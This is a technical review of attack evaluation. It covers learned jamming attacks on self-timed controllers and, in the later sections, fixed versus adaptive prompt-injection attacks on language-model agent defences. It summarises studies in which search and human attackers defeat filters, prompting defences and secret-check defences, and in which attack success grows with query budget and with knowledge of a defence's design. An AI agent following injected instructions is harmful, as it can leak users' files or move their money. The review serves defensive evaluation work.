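Each machine has one conventional controller and three learned ones. The conventional controller sends a command at every tick. It multiplies each deviation from the target by a fixed number and adds up the results. A learned controller chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one, from one to eight ticks, and the machine keeps applying the last command in the meantime. Training rewarded stability and long waits, and the three learned controllers differ in the weight given to long waits (1, 6 or 14).

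The override checks each command from a learned controller before it goes out. It predicts the machine's tilt at the next update and intervenes if the prediction exceeds 8.6° on the pendulum, 12° on the cart-pole or 9.6° on the quadrotor. On the cart-pole and the quadrotor, it also intervenes when the machine gets close to its position limits. When it intervenes, it sends the conventional controller's command instead and requests another update after one tick. The conventional controller has no override because it already does at every tick what the override does when it intervenes.

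Haroon and colleagues support the override with a proof about a number V, which is zero at the target and grows with tilt, speed and displacement. On a simplified model of each machine, an override command never increases V over the following tick. The proof assumes that the command arrives. During a jam, the machine receives no new commands and holds the last one, so the override can detect the danger and still have no effect.

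### Three jammers and a control

The periodic jammer alternates between a four-tick jam and a pause. It jammed between 49% and 82% of the time, depending on the controller. A one-tick pause after each jam would give 80%, close to the 82% measured against the quadrotor's conventional controller, which updates at every tick. The lower shares against learned controllers suggest that each pause lasts until the controller's next update. If so, the attack's timing depends partly on the controller, and the periodic jammer isn't strictly blind.

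The greedy jammer is a state-machine attack with two modes. It reads the machine's state and predicts whether a jam would make V rise. If so, it jams for eight ticks, the longest jam allowed, and then checks again. In practice, it waited until it first predicted a rise and then jammed almost without a break.

The learned jammer observes the same state as the greedy jammer and chooses a jam of zero to eight ticks. Haroon and colleagues trained it with deep Q-learning, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network. Because both jammers have the same information, they treat the difference between the two jammers' results as the value of planning over several steps. This is mostly fair, but the learned jammer can also choose short jams, which the greedy one can't. A greedy rule that could also choose the jam length would have made the comparison cleaner.

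The fourth condition was no jamming at all, which shows how often each controller fails unaided.

For each machine, Haroon and colleagues trained jammers with seven different penalties for jamming, against four controllers, using three seeds per combination. They evaluated each of the resulting 252 jammers (84 per machine) over 100 episodes. The main results include only the 36 jammers trained with the highest penalty.

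The main measure is the average number of jammed seconds in episodes that ended in a crash, so it leaves out jamming in episodes where the attack failed. Suppose a jammer crashes the machine in 58 of 100 episodes with 2 seconds of jamming each, and jams for 10 seconds in each of the other 42 without causing a crash. The measure gives 2 seconds per crash, but counting all the jamming gives (58 × 2 + 42 × 10)/58, or about 9.2 seconds per crash. The figures are therefore incomplete without the crash rates.

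### Results

The table gives jammed seconds per crash, so a lower number means a more efficient attack. The learned jammer's results also include the standard deviation across the three seeds. Every attack crashed the machine in every episode unless the table lists a different crash rate.

| Controller | Average time between updates (s) | Periodic | Greedy | Learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
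| Pendulum, conventional | 0.050 | 1.400 (3% crashed) | 1.076 (87% crashed) | 1.136 ± 0.068 |
| Pendulum, weight 1 | 0.276 | 1.548 | 1.044 | 1.064 ± 0.100 |
| Pendulum, weight 6 | 0.398 | 1.986 | 1.076 | 1.119 ± 0.050 |
| Pendulum, weight 14 | 0.382 | 2.572 | 1.048 | 1.130 ± 0.073 |
| Cart-pole, conventional | 0.040 | No crashes | 0.889 (95% crashed) | 0.876 ± 0.033 |
| Cart-pole, weight 1 | 0.087 | 0.592 | 0.890 | 0.545 ± 0.188 |
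| Cart-pole, weight 6 | 0.201 | 0.342 | 0.861 | 0.320 ± 0.000 |
| Cart-pole, weight 14 | 0.316 | 0.606 | 0.906 | 0.396 ± 0.014 |
| Quadrotor, conventional | 0.040 | 1.994 | 2.074 (58% crashed) | 0.755 ± 0.099 |
| Quadrotor, weight 1 | 0.108 | 0.602 | 1.558 | 1.068 ± 0.868 |
| Quadrotor, weight 6 | 0.206 | 0.637 | 1.846 | 1.237 ± 0.750 |
| Quadrotor, weight 14 | 0.257 | 0.920 | 1.830 | 0.654 ± 0.195 |

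The learned jammer was the only one that crashed all twelve controllers in every episode. This is the study's most robust result, but it is partly due to a poorly chosen schedule for the periodic jammer. That schedule blocks four of every five ticks, so a conventional controller still updates every 0.25 seconds on the pendulum and every 0.20 seconds on the other machines. The cart-pole can tolerate updates that infrequent, and the pendulum nearly always can, but the quadrotor can't.

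A jammer that blocked seven of every eight ticks would very probably have crashed the pendulum and the cart-pole as well, with roughly one to two seconds of jamming. It would have imposed update intervals of 0.40 seconds on the pendulum and 0.32 on the cart-pole. Haroon and colleagues had already run the conventional controller without an attack at nearly the same intervals, 0.397 and 0.317 seconds, and at 0.290 seconds on the quadrotor. It lost control of all three machines, after 1.1 to 2.4 seconds on average. The study did not test this jammer, as it tried only one periodic schedule.

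Haroon and colleagues call a learned jammer "strategic" if its average is lower than those of both hand-written jammers and its spread across seeds is small compared with the smaller of the two gaps between its average and theirs. Four of the twelve cases passed: the cart-pole with weight 6 and with weight 14, and the quadrotor with the conventional controller and with weight 14.

Two of those four are doubtful. On the quadrotor with weight 14, the learned jammer beat the periodic one by 0.266 seconds, but the spread in its results was 0.195 seconds, or 73% of that gap. The test doesn't define "small" numerically, and Haroon and colleagues call this the weakest of the four. The cart-pole controller with weight 6 fell in 31% of episodes with no jamming. If those falls were spread evenly over the 50 seconds, less than 1% of episodes would end in such a fall in any one second, so they would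 account for few of the crashes under attack, which come quickly. But a controller this close to failing is a poor substitute for a working one. The learned jammer's lead there was also only 0.022 seconds, about half a tick.

Against the cart-pole controller with weight 14, the learned jammer waited for the pole to drift before it jammed. In one typical episode, it brought the pole down in 0.56 seconds, compared with 0.64 for the greedy jammer, which jammed without a break, and 1.32 for the periodic one. The learned jammer still beat the greedy one when Haroon and colleagues lowered the penalty for jamming from 10 to as little as 0.1, so its advantage didn't depend on one value of the penalty.

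### The pendulum, where the greedy rule was enough

The learned jammer used 2% to 8% more jamming time than the greedy one against the pendulum's three learned controllers, a difference of less than two ticks. It used 6% more against the conventional controller, but that comparison favours the greedy jammer because its average leaves out the 13 episodes it failed to win. If those episodes were the hardest, the two jammers may have been equally efficient on the rest.

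An attacker gains little from timing here because, without fresh commands, a pendulum's small tilt grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.26 seconds. The tilt therefore takes roughly a second to grow from 1° to 60°, and the controller can't correct it until the jam ends. The four controllers update at very different rates, yet with each of them the pendulum fell after 1.06 to 1.14 seconds of jamming by the learned attacker.

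Haroon and colleagues conclude that on the pendulum, training made the attack more reliable but not more efficient. Even that reliability didn't need much training, since the hand-written attack that jams continuously was nearly as reliable.

### The lower bound on jamming

Haroon and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of ticks an attacker has to jam. The reasoning behind such a bound fits in one formula. If one jammed tick can multiply V by at most g, the number of jammed ticks n needed for a crash satisfies

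n ≥ ln(V_crash / V_start) / ln g

where V_start is the value of V when the jam begins and V_crash is the lowest value at which the machine can be past its limits. Suppose V_crash is 100 times V_start and g is 1.4. The right-hand side is 13.7, so no attacker can cause a crash with fewer than 14 jammed ticks.

The bound applies to an attacker who jams from the start, against a controller that keeps V falling whenever its commands get through. Waiting gives such a controller time to lower V, which makes the attacker's task harder. If V has dropped to 0.87 of its starting value when the jam begins, the minimum in the example rises from 14 ticks to 15. Pausing halfway has the same drawback, which is a reason to jam in one block.

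Earlier theory supports the same conclusion. In *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Scheduling with Energy Constraint over Packet-Dropping Networks*, Qin, Li and colleagues studied an attacker with limited energy who decides when to block a sensor's messages to a remote program that estimates a machine's state. According to Haroon and colleagues, this line of work proved that the attacker should block consecutive messages. Haroon and colleagues' own bound gives a similar result for controllers that choose their own update times. The bound holds for a linear approximation of each machine, but the experiments use the full nonlinear simulation, so a measured attack could in principle do better than the bound allows.

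Haroon and colleagues measured how many jammed ticks are enough to cause a crash, which a lower bound doesn't show. They jammed the conventional controllers in one unbroken block from the start and looked for the shortest block that caused a crash in 95% of episodes.

| Conventional controller | Shortest block that crashes 95% of episodes (ticks) | Learned jammer, average (ticks) | Learned jammer, 95th percentile (ticks) |
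| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 30 | 22.7 | 34 |
| Cart-pole | 30 | 21.9 | 35 |
| Quadrotor | More than 80 | 18.9 | 31 |

The first two columns of numbers compare the learned jammer's average with a threshold for the block that has to cover nearly all episodes. This makes the learned jammer appear to need 24% to 76% fewer ticks than the block, but such a comparison can show a difference even between identical attacks. If a block crashes half of all episodes after 20 ticks and the other half after 30, its average is 25 and its 95% threshold is 30.

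The last column corrects for this by giving the number of ticks needed to cover 95% of episodes. By this measure, the learned jammer needed slightly more ticks than the block on the pendulum and the cart-pole, and less than half as many on the quadrotor. From the averages alone, it would have appeared to need fewer on all three machines. Haroon and colleagues make this correction themselves.

### The quadrotor's conventional controller

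The study's strongest evidence that a learned attack can find something hand-written attacks miss comes from the quadrotor's conventional controller. The learned jammer needed 0.755 seconds of jamming per crash, compared with 1.994 for the periodic jammer and 2.074 for the greedy one. The greedy jammer failed to crash the quadrotor in 42% of episodes, and an unbroken jam of 80 ticks (3.2 seconds) crashed it in less than 95%.

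The learned jammer let one tick pass and then jammed in an average of 1.79 blocks. It jammed for 18.9 ticks on average, or 91% of the time until the crash, which leaves just under two free ticks per episode. One is the wait at the start, and in most episodes the other must be a gap of about one tick between two blocks.

By the time the first block began, V had fallen to 0.87 of its starting value, which raised the bound by one tick. The learned jammer's advantage must therefore have come from how it arranged the jamming afterwards, not from waiting for a more vulnerable state. Haroon and colleagues attribute the advantage to the number of ways a quadrotor can crash, since it can tilt too far, drift sideways, or rise or sink too much. Another possible explanation is that the short gap lets through one correction, which the next block then freezes. A correction that would be right for 0.04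 seconds can tip the drone over if it lasts for half a second. If so, the attacker gives up one tick of jamming to hold a more damaging command in place, which a rule that looks only one step ahead would never do.

It is less clear that the attack needs to observe anything. A tester could write "wait one tick, jam for *a* ticks, pause for one, then jam until the crash" and sweep *a* from 1 to 20. If any value of *a* gave a result close to 0.755 seconds, the weakness would be structural. If none did, that would be much better evidence that the learned jammer was responding to the drone's state. The study includes no such sweep. The gap shows that one periodic schedule and one greedy rule were weak attacks here, which is not enough to call the weakness timing-dependent.

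### Where the periodic jammer won

Only the quadrotor controllers with weights 1 and 6 had a measured S above 1. The periodic jammer needed a little over half as much jamming time per crash as the learned one.

The jammer learns to jam constantly partly because of its reward, which Haroon and colleagues built as a mirror image of the controllers' reward. One part is proportional to V, and another gives a fixed bonus whenever V rises, however slightly. When the drone is almost level, the first part is close to zero, but the jammer can still collect the fixed bonus for any small drift. Haroon and colleagues suggest a reward that fades to zero near the safe position, but they haven't tested it.

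The averages also don't show how much the three seeds differed. With weight 1, the standard deviation of 0.868 is almost as large as the average of 1.068. For three numbers with that average and spread, the lowest can be at most 1.068 − 0.868/√3, or about 0.567 seconds. So at least one of the three trained jammers beat the periodic jammer's 0.602 seconds, but the training method didn't find the better attack reliably. With weight 6, the same calculation shows only that the best seed needed at most 0.804 seconds, so the periodic jammer may have beaten all three.

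The study doesn't report the result for the best seed, which matters more in a safety test than the average. The same applies to the cart-pole with weight 1, which failed the test for strategic timing because its results varied widely between seeds. The average was 0.545 seconds, but the best seed must have needed 0.437 seconds or less, about a quarter less than the periodic jammer.

### How much depended on the training

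The jammers' reward also includes a bonus for causing a crash. Haroon and colleagues first set it to 1,000 points, to match the crash penalty used to train the controllers. That was at least a hundred times larger than the difference between the deductions for jamming all the time and jamming half the time. As a result, the network's estimates reflected little except whether a crash was coming, and it couldn't learn when jamming was worth the deduction. They then reduced the bonus to 100 for every machine and every penalty. With the first value, the learned jammers would probably have wasted more jamming time, and the case for strategic timing would have looked weaker on the same controllers.

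Haroon and colleagues used only one learning algorithm for the jammers, so a jammer trained by another method might do much better or much worse than the published ones. The choice of algorithm made a large difference for the controllers. The best pendulum controllers trained with deep Q-learning waited 0.397 seconds between updates on average. The best trained with PPO waited only about 0.09 seconds, and some of those relied on the override for most of their commands.

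A test meant to show how robust the learned jammers are gives another sign that they fell short. On the quadrotor with weight 14, Haroon and colleagues retrained the jammer with random errors in its observations, as a real attacker tracking a drone might have. In a separate run, they hid all the velocities. The jammer still crashed the drone in every episode, taking between 0.471 and 0.681 seconds on average, while the periodic jammer took 0.920 seconds and the greedy one at least 1.747.

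At all four noise levels, the attacker needed less jamming on average than the 0.654 seconds it needed with perfect observations. An attacker with perfect observations can always add the same errors and run the noisy jammer, so its best possible attack needs no more than the lowest noisy result, 0.471 seconds. With three seeds per setting and spreads of up to 0.195 seconds, the differences could be due to chance, but the figure in the main results still overstates the jamming needed by more than a third.

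### What the override contributed

The three controllers with a safety override were no harder to crash than the conventional controller, which had none. On the pendulum, the most efficient attack needed about the same jamming time to crash each of the four. On the cart-pole, the learned jammer needed 0.876 seconds of jamming to crash the conventional controller and between 0.320 and 0.545 seconds to crash those with an override. On the quadrotor, the most efficient attack needed 0.755 seconds for the conventional controller and between 0.602 and 0.654 seconds for the others.

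This doesn't show that the override makes a machine easier to crash, because the controllers that have it also update less often, and the jammers may be exploiting that instead. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to jam the same learned controllers with the override switched off, which Haroon and colleagues didn't do. Switching it off would probably change little during a jam, since the override's commands travel over the jammed link. A fallback that ran on the machine itself would not have this problem.

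Haroon and colleagues reported that the override prevented every violation of its tilt threshold "by construction", but in the control condition, with no attack, the cart-pole controller with weight 6 fell in 31% of episodes despite the override. Their proof covers V on the simplified model, and they note that a falling V doesn't guarantee that the tilt stays within its limit. The override also leaves little margin on the cart-pole, because it intervenes only when it predicts a tilt of 12°, the angle that counts as a crash.

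## Fixed prompts and adaptive attackers against language-model defences

The jammers could choose only when to block a link, whereas attackers on language models mostly choose words. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives harmful help it would otherwise refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, while it works for someone else. Prompt injection is especially dangerous with AI agents, because an agent that follows the hidden instructions may send files or move money.

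The fixed attack in these tests is usually a stored set of texts. Many of the studies below use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent with tools for email, travel bookings and similar work. Each case pairs a user's legitimate request with a harmful task, and AgentDojo supplies prewritten text for inserting the harmful task into what the agent reads. Instead of the harm rate, testers report the attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the harmful task. This measure does not account for time, and it counts a trivial email the same as a stolen database.

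### Adapting the words

An adaptive attacker here rewords the injection until it works. Most language-model defences judge each text on its own, regardless of when it arrives. If the stored texts fail and the reworded ones succeed, the result therefore doesn't indicate a timing-dependent weakness in most of these defences, though it resembles the outcome that usually suggests one.

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published test results for agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest stored attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, then wrote new attacks using some of the user tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked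 in three other simulated environments.

The new attack was blind, because somebody wrote its text in advance and nobody had to watch the agent and wait for the right moment to use it. Its 81% success rate therefore belongs in the numerator of S. Since no attack can succeed in more than 100% of cases, S for these cases is at least 0.81, which means the weakness is structural. Dividing 11 by 81 gives only 0.14 because the stored texts were a poor choice of blind attack.

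Timing does matter for defences that keep a record of past behaviour, such as the trust weights that Abedini and colleagues tested or a service that suspends an account after several suspicious requests. Testers of these defences have to vary the wording and the timing separately.

For other defences, a gap suggests that the defence fits the known examples. This conclusion still needs checking, because the stored texts may be weak even against undefended models.

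### Twelve defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences of four types:

- Prompting defences change what the model reads. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a specially optimised instruction against jailbreaks.
- Trained defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) adjust the model itself, using examples of attacks.
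- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) are separate programs that try to recognise an attack.
- Secret-knowledge defences (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

Nasr and colleagues used four families of attacker, based on gradients, reinforcement learning, search and human effort. The search attacker uses one language model to improve on earlier attempts and a second to score the results, with up to 800 queries per case. The researchers chose the attackers they thought most likely to work against each defence, rather than running all of them every time, and checked by hand that the successes didn't exploit errors in the scoring.

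Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the stored attacks had succeeded in as few as 1% of cases, while the search succeeded in more than 95%. The developers of MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate, but the search reached 96%. The trained attacker succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers. PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but 71% of attacks still succeeded against it.

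These headline figures don't show how the same attacks performed without a defence. The table adds that comparison for two of the four models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, on 80 AgentDojo cases. "Useful work" is the share of legitimate tasks that the Gemini agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Defence | Useful work, Gemini | Stored attack, Gemini | Search, Gemini | Stored attack, GPT-5 Mini | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
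| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On Gemini, Spotlighting made almost no difference to either attack. The gap between 28% and 99% is not evidence that Spotlighting fits known examples, because the undefended model has the same gap. The headline 1% came from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model whose training already limited the stored attack's success rate to 5%. Most of the apparent protection came from that training, which also failed under the search.

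PIGuard and MELON, by contrast, cut the stored attack's success rate from 30% to zero. Against the search, PIGuard removed only 29% of the successes and MELON 11%. Their protection shrank when the wording changed, which is much better evidence that a defence is fitted to known examples. With PIGuard, the agent also completed only about half as much useful work.

With GPT-5 Mini, the stored attack failed everywhere, so it couldn't distinguish good defences from useless ones. The search had success rates from 47% to 81%. Each rate has a standard error of about five points and comes from a single search per case. The difference between Spotlighting and no defence is therefore probably real, but the difference between Prompt Sandwiching and no defence could easily be chance. None of the rates reached 90%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search budget would change this, but they didn't test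 it.

A defence that eventually fails may still slow an attacker down. Among successful searches on Gemini, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. The delay matters mainly when the attacker has to search on the live system.

Knowing the design also helped the attacker. The defence MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and compares the actions of the two runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search program with no information about MELON succeeded in 76% of cases. Given MELON's published description and implementation, it succeeded in 95%. A test that withheld the design would therefore have understated the attacker's success rate by a fifth.

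### People and search programs

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants and the search program both attacked the same 29 scenarios, each a combination of model, defence and task. The search program succeeded in 69% of them, while in each scenario at least one contestant succeeded.

This comparison favours the people, because many of them attempted each scenario and the search had one run. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. The gap is smaller between the search and individual contestants. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% of them, and the search did better than the other two.

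For a safety test, though, the relevant figure is the collective one. People broke some scenarios that the search did not, which proves that the search missed attacks. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend that developers spend some time trying to break their own defences by hand.

When people in the contest attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash in one scenario, 28.8% of their submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7% succeeded against Spotlighting. The contest rewarded the shortest successful text, so anyone who had found a working attack had a reason to keep submitting variations of it. The share of successful submissions therefore depends on how the contestants spent their time as well as on the defence, and the higher share against Spotlighting doesn't mean that it helped them.

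A larger contest had a similar result. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. With so many attempts, a single failure is weak evidence of how secure a model is, so the number of successful attacks is more informative. That number differed sharply between models, and more capable models weren't consistently safer.

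### How large the gap is

Later studies found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks, partly because their attackers and models were different. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated the adaptive attacker so that other researchers can repeat the test. A language model rewrites the injection. Its only feedback is the number of cases in which each version succeeded, and it has no information about which defence is in use. Against the PIGuard defence on GPT-4o-mini, this raised the attack success rate from zero to 28.0%.

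Adaptive attacks on the same filter thus succeed 28%, 49% or 71% of the time, depending on the study and the model. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which is far more informative than a count of successes. A tester who reports an adaptive success rate without describing the attacker's feedback and budget leaves out much of what determines that rate.

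AutoDojo's design can also make an adaptive attack look weaker than a fixed one. The search starts from stored attacks but returns the best text it generated, even if a stored attack did better. Keeping the stored attacks among the candidates would prevent this.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared several fixed and six adaptive attacks on AgentDojo. For each defence, they took the highest success rate among attacks of each kind. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average of these rates across defences rose from 21.7% under fixed attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

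However, the two averages come from different sets of cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, and the adaptive ones, which take more resources to run, on 40 cases that He and colleagues call a "vulnerable subset". For example, a fixed attack that succeeds in 84 of 420 cases has a success rate of 20%, but the same attack would succeed in most of a set of 40 cases picked mainly from those 84. Some of the reported rise may therefore come from the selection of cases. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would have shown whether it does, with little extra work.

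The study also introduces a defence called RETA, which trains the model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. The six adaptive attacks succeeded against it in 2.92% of cases on one model and 3.75% on the other. If every attack ran on 40 cases, that is 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts per model. The same attacks succeeded much more often against other defences, so they weren't weak in general, but they may have suited those defences better than RETA. The results don't include attacks by anyone outside the team.

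An attacker's search budget can reverse a test's conclusion. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran attacks for up to 500 rounds against defences that rely on the model to obey instructions. The strongest defence held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost totally, so a test of 200 rounds would have missed the failure.

In the same study, a filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If the attacks were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the leak rate would be about 0.02%, but only for this attacker.

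### When the ranking reverses

A fixed test that gives the wrong success rates could still identify the better of two defences. On Gemini, the stored attack ranked the defences fairly well. It placed PIGuard and MELON first and Protect AI third, and the search produced nearly the same order, with Model Armor as the main exception.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, found a case in which the order reversed. They compared two ways of training a model to treat a prompt that contains an attack like the same prompt without it. One method, BCT, trains the model's written output. The other, ACT, trains the numbers inside the network just before the model starts its answer. The results on the model GPT-OSS-20B were:

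| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of the trained attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BCT | 4.4% | 57.4% |
| ACT | 29.6% | 37.0% |

A team that chose a defence by its results on the fixed attacks would have picked BCT, which failed more often under the trained attacker. BCT learns to reproduce particular answers to the training attacks, which may explain why it transferred less well to new wordings.

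The two columns come from different benchmarks, so the difference in tasks may explain part of the reversal. The fixed-attack rates are for simple classification tasks, while the trained attacker worked on general instructions. But Shah and colleagues report that BCT was also ahead on fixed attacks more generally for this model, by a smaller margin.

The reversal also depends on how well each attacker learned. Shah and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each defended model, and a poor training run against ACT would make ACT look better than it is. ACT had the advantage under the trained attacker on three of the other four models, but neither defence was really effective on one of those three, Gemma-4-E4B-it. The evidence is enough to rule out choosing a defence by fixed attacks alone, though it doesn't establish how often that choice would be wrong.

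### Limiting what the agent may do

Most of the defences so far try to recognise or resist malicious text. Another approach is to assume that the model may obey it, and to use ordinary code to restrict the actions that can follow. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that plan all actions before reading any untrusted text, because an injection couldn't affect the plan in most of their scenarios. Agents with such defences can't do tasks in which the right action depends on what they read.

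Progent is a more flexible design that checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested it with the small model Qwen2.5-7B in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Progent reduced the success rate of the stored attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack that the researchers wrote by hand succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

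The 2.6% adds little evidence of safety, because an adaptive attack that does worse than the stored one is weak. Narisetty and colleagues themselves describe the result as one small data point with a single template. AutoDojo provides somewhat better evidence. On GPT-4o-mini, five defences had kept the stored attacks' success rate near zero, and the automated attacker raised it against all but Progent.

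Permissions work best when the user has said precisely what the agent should do. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and told the agent to follow whatever a document said. Even with a perfect set of rules, an injected instruction is then hard to distinguish from the user's task. Benchmarks full of precise requests will therefore overstate how well permissions work in ordinary use.

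Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, supports an authorisation rule with exhaustive checking. Every input has a trust level that depends on its source, regardless of its content. Combining inputs can never raise the level, and an action goes ahead only if the inputs that control it are trusted enough. A program checked all 8,729 configurations of a finite version of the rule and found none in which an untrusted input could authorise an action. A short proof extends the result to any number of inputs.

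Adaptive attackers then tried 12 times to make the system take an unauthorised action and failed each time. This is weak evidence, because zero successes in 12 independent attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 22%. The exhaustive check is much stronger evidence because, like the limit on the cumulative-sum monitor, it covers every attacker, including those nobody has trained and those that choose when to attack. It assumes that the system labels each input's source correctly and that nobody has tampered with the code that enforces the rule.

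The guarantee covers actions but not the text the model writes, which an attacker can still influence, so Shkolnikov had to measure how well the system resisted such attacks. It resisted 94% of the fixed attacks and 87% of the adaptive ones, but with only 30 scenarios for each adaptive attacker, the difference could be due to chance. Each attacker also had only ten attempts per scenario, while some defences have failed only after about 250 rounds. Shkolnikov designed both the system and the attacks, and calls a defence that its own author couldn't break "only a floor".

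### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can often try again, and a language model may respond differently to the same text each time. CAISI repeated five harmful tasks 25 times each. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% when at least one success in 25 attempts counted as a success.

If attacks had a 57% chance of success on each attempt at every task, 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded on all five tasks. The success rate rose to only 80%, which means that nearly every attempt failed on some tasks while attacks succeeded easily on others. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately. In its results, downloading and running a malicious program was both easy to achieve and very damaging, which an average over all five tasks would hide.

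Developers have also measured repeated attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The single-attempt figure alone would greatly understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

The other rates can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, success would reach 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The actual rate after a hundred attempts was 63%, so the attacks still failed in more than a third of cases. Narisetty and colleagues describe the probability of failure as climbing "toward certainty", but these figures don't support that. They show that the number of attempts matters as much as the choice of attack, so limiting how often an outsider can try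 may help a developer more than halving the single-attempt rate.

### Why testers keep stored attacks

Stored texts, like other fixed attacks, make good regression tests. Some real attackers also copy known texts. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. The success rate of stored texts is a reasonable estimate of how often those attackers would succeed.

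A set of fixed prompts must be hard enough to compare defences. Every defence on GPT-5 Mini had a rate of zero, so the results did not show how the defences differed. The prompts must also be new to the defences, since a developer who has trained on the same wordings will get a low rate that is little evidence of how the defence handles other wordings. Adaptive attacks avoid both problems but make comparisons less fair in another way, because the attacker may search well against one defence and badly against the next.

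One remedy is to store the successful texts from each adaptive search and run all of them against every defence. A text that gets past PIGuard may also get past Model Armor, even if the search against Model Armor did not find it. The tester still needs a fresh search for each defence, since the stored texts may be tailored to the defences used in earlier searches.

In the 13-model contest, CAISI found that attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A set of attacks collected from weak models will therefore soon be too easy to resist, so testers should collect attacks that work on the most robust model they have.

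They also need variety. He and colleagues trained a model on attacks generated by a reinforcement learner, most of which turned out to be versions of two templates. The model became better at resisting attacks like those, but the success rate of a family of attacks it hadn't seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. A large stored set has the same flaw if it consists of one attacker's favourite trick reworded many times.

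## Separating timing from structure, and reporting the result

When a learned attack does far more harm than every fixed one, timing is only one possible reason. The learned attack may react to something it observes, or it may follow a better schedule that needs no observation. It may also use more effective actions or more information about the mechanism. A tester can narrow down the reason by changing one part of the attack at a time and measuring the harm again.

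| Follow-up test | If most of the harm remains | If most of the harm disappears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay the recorded schedule on fresh runs, without letting the attack observe | The weakness is structural | The attack needs its observations, or the recording is a poor blind schedule |
| Shuffle the times of the actions but keep their number | Only the amount of attacking matters | The order or spacing matters, with or without observation |
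| Keep the timing but use simpler actions | The choice of action adds little | The choice of action matters |
| Rewrite the attack as a small state machine | The tester has found rules that are enough to do the harm | The rewrite lacks a signal, a threshold or some memory |
| Run the attack against other mechanisms | The mechanisms probably share the weakness | The attack is specific to its target, though the weakness may not be |
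| Repair the fault and train a new attacker | The repair was incomplete, or the mechanism has another weakness | The repair worked, or the new attacker trained badly |

### Replaying and shuffling

A replay has to run against fresh random events. With the original seeds, a simulator would repeat the original run exactly, and the replay would succeed whatever the attack relied on. If the mechanism follows a timetable, like Scheme T's, the tester should also start the replay at random points in the timetable.

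The invented gateway grants trust after 20 harmless steps and catches harmful acts during alerts. Suppose training produces an attacker that sees the alerts and attacks at every calm step, for the maximum harm rate of 0.667. The recording of its actions begins with 20 harmless steps, but every later pause lasts only five steps, the length of an alert. On a fresh run the alerts come at other times, so a replay of the recording completes about five harmful acts on average before the gateway catches one during an alert. The replay then never pauses long enough to regain trust, so its long-run harm rate is zero.

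S is at least 0.151/0.667 ≈ 0.23, because the best schedule in the earlier sweep did 0.151 units of harm per step without observing anything. Using the replay as the numerator instead would give 0. A replay is only one blind attack, and often a poor one, because the original attacker never had to recover from mistakes it couldn't see. A successful replay is therefore much more informative than a failed one. After a failure, the tester can train a second attacker that observes only a clock, with the same search budget, and use the highest harm rate that any blind attack achieves as the numerator.

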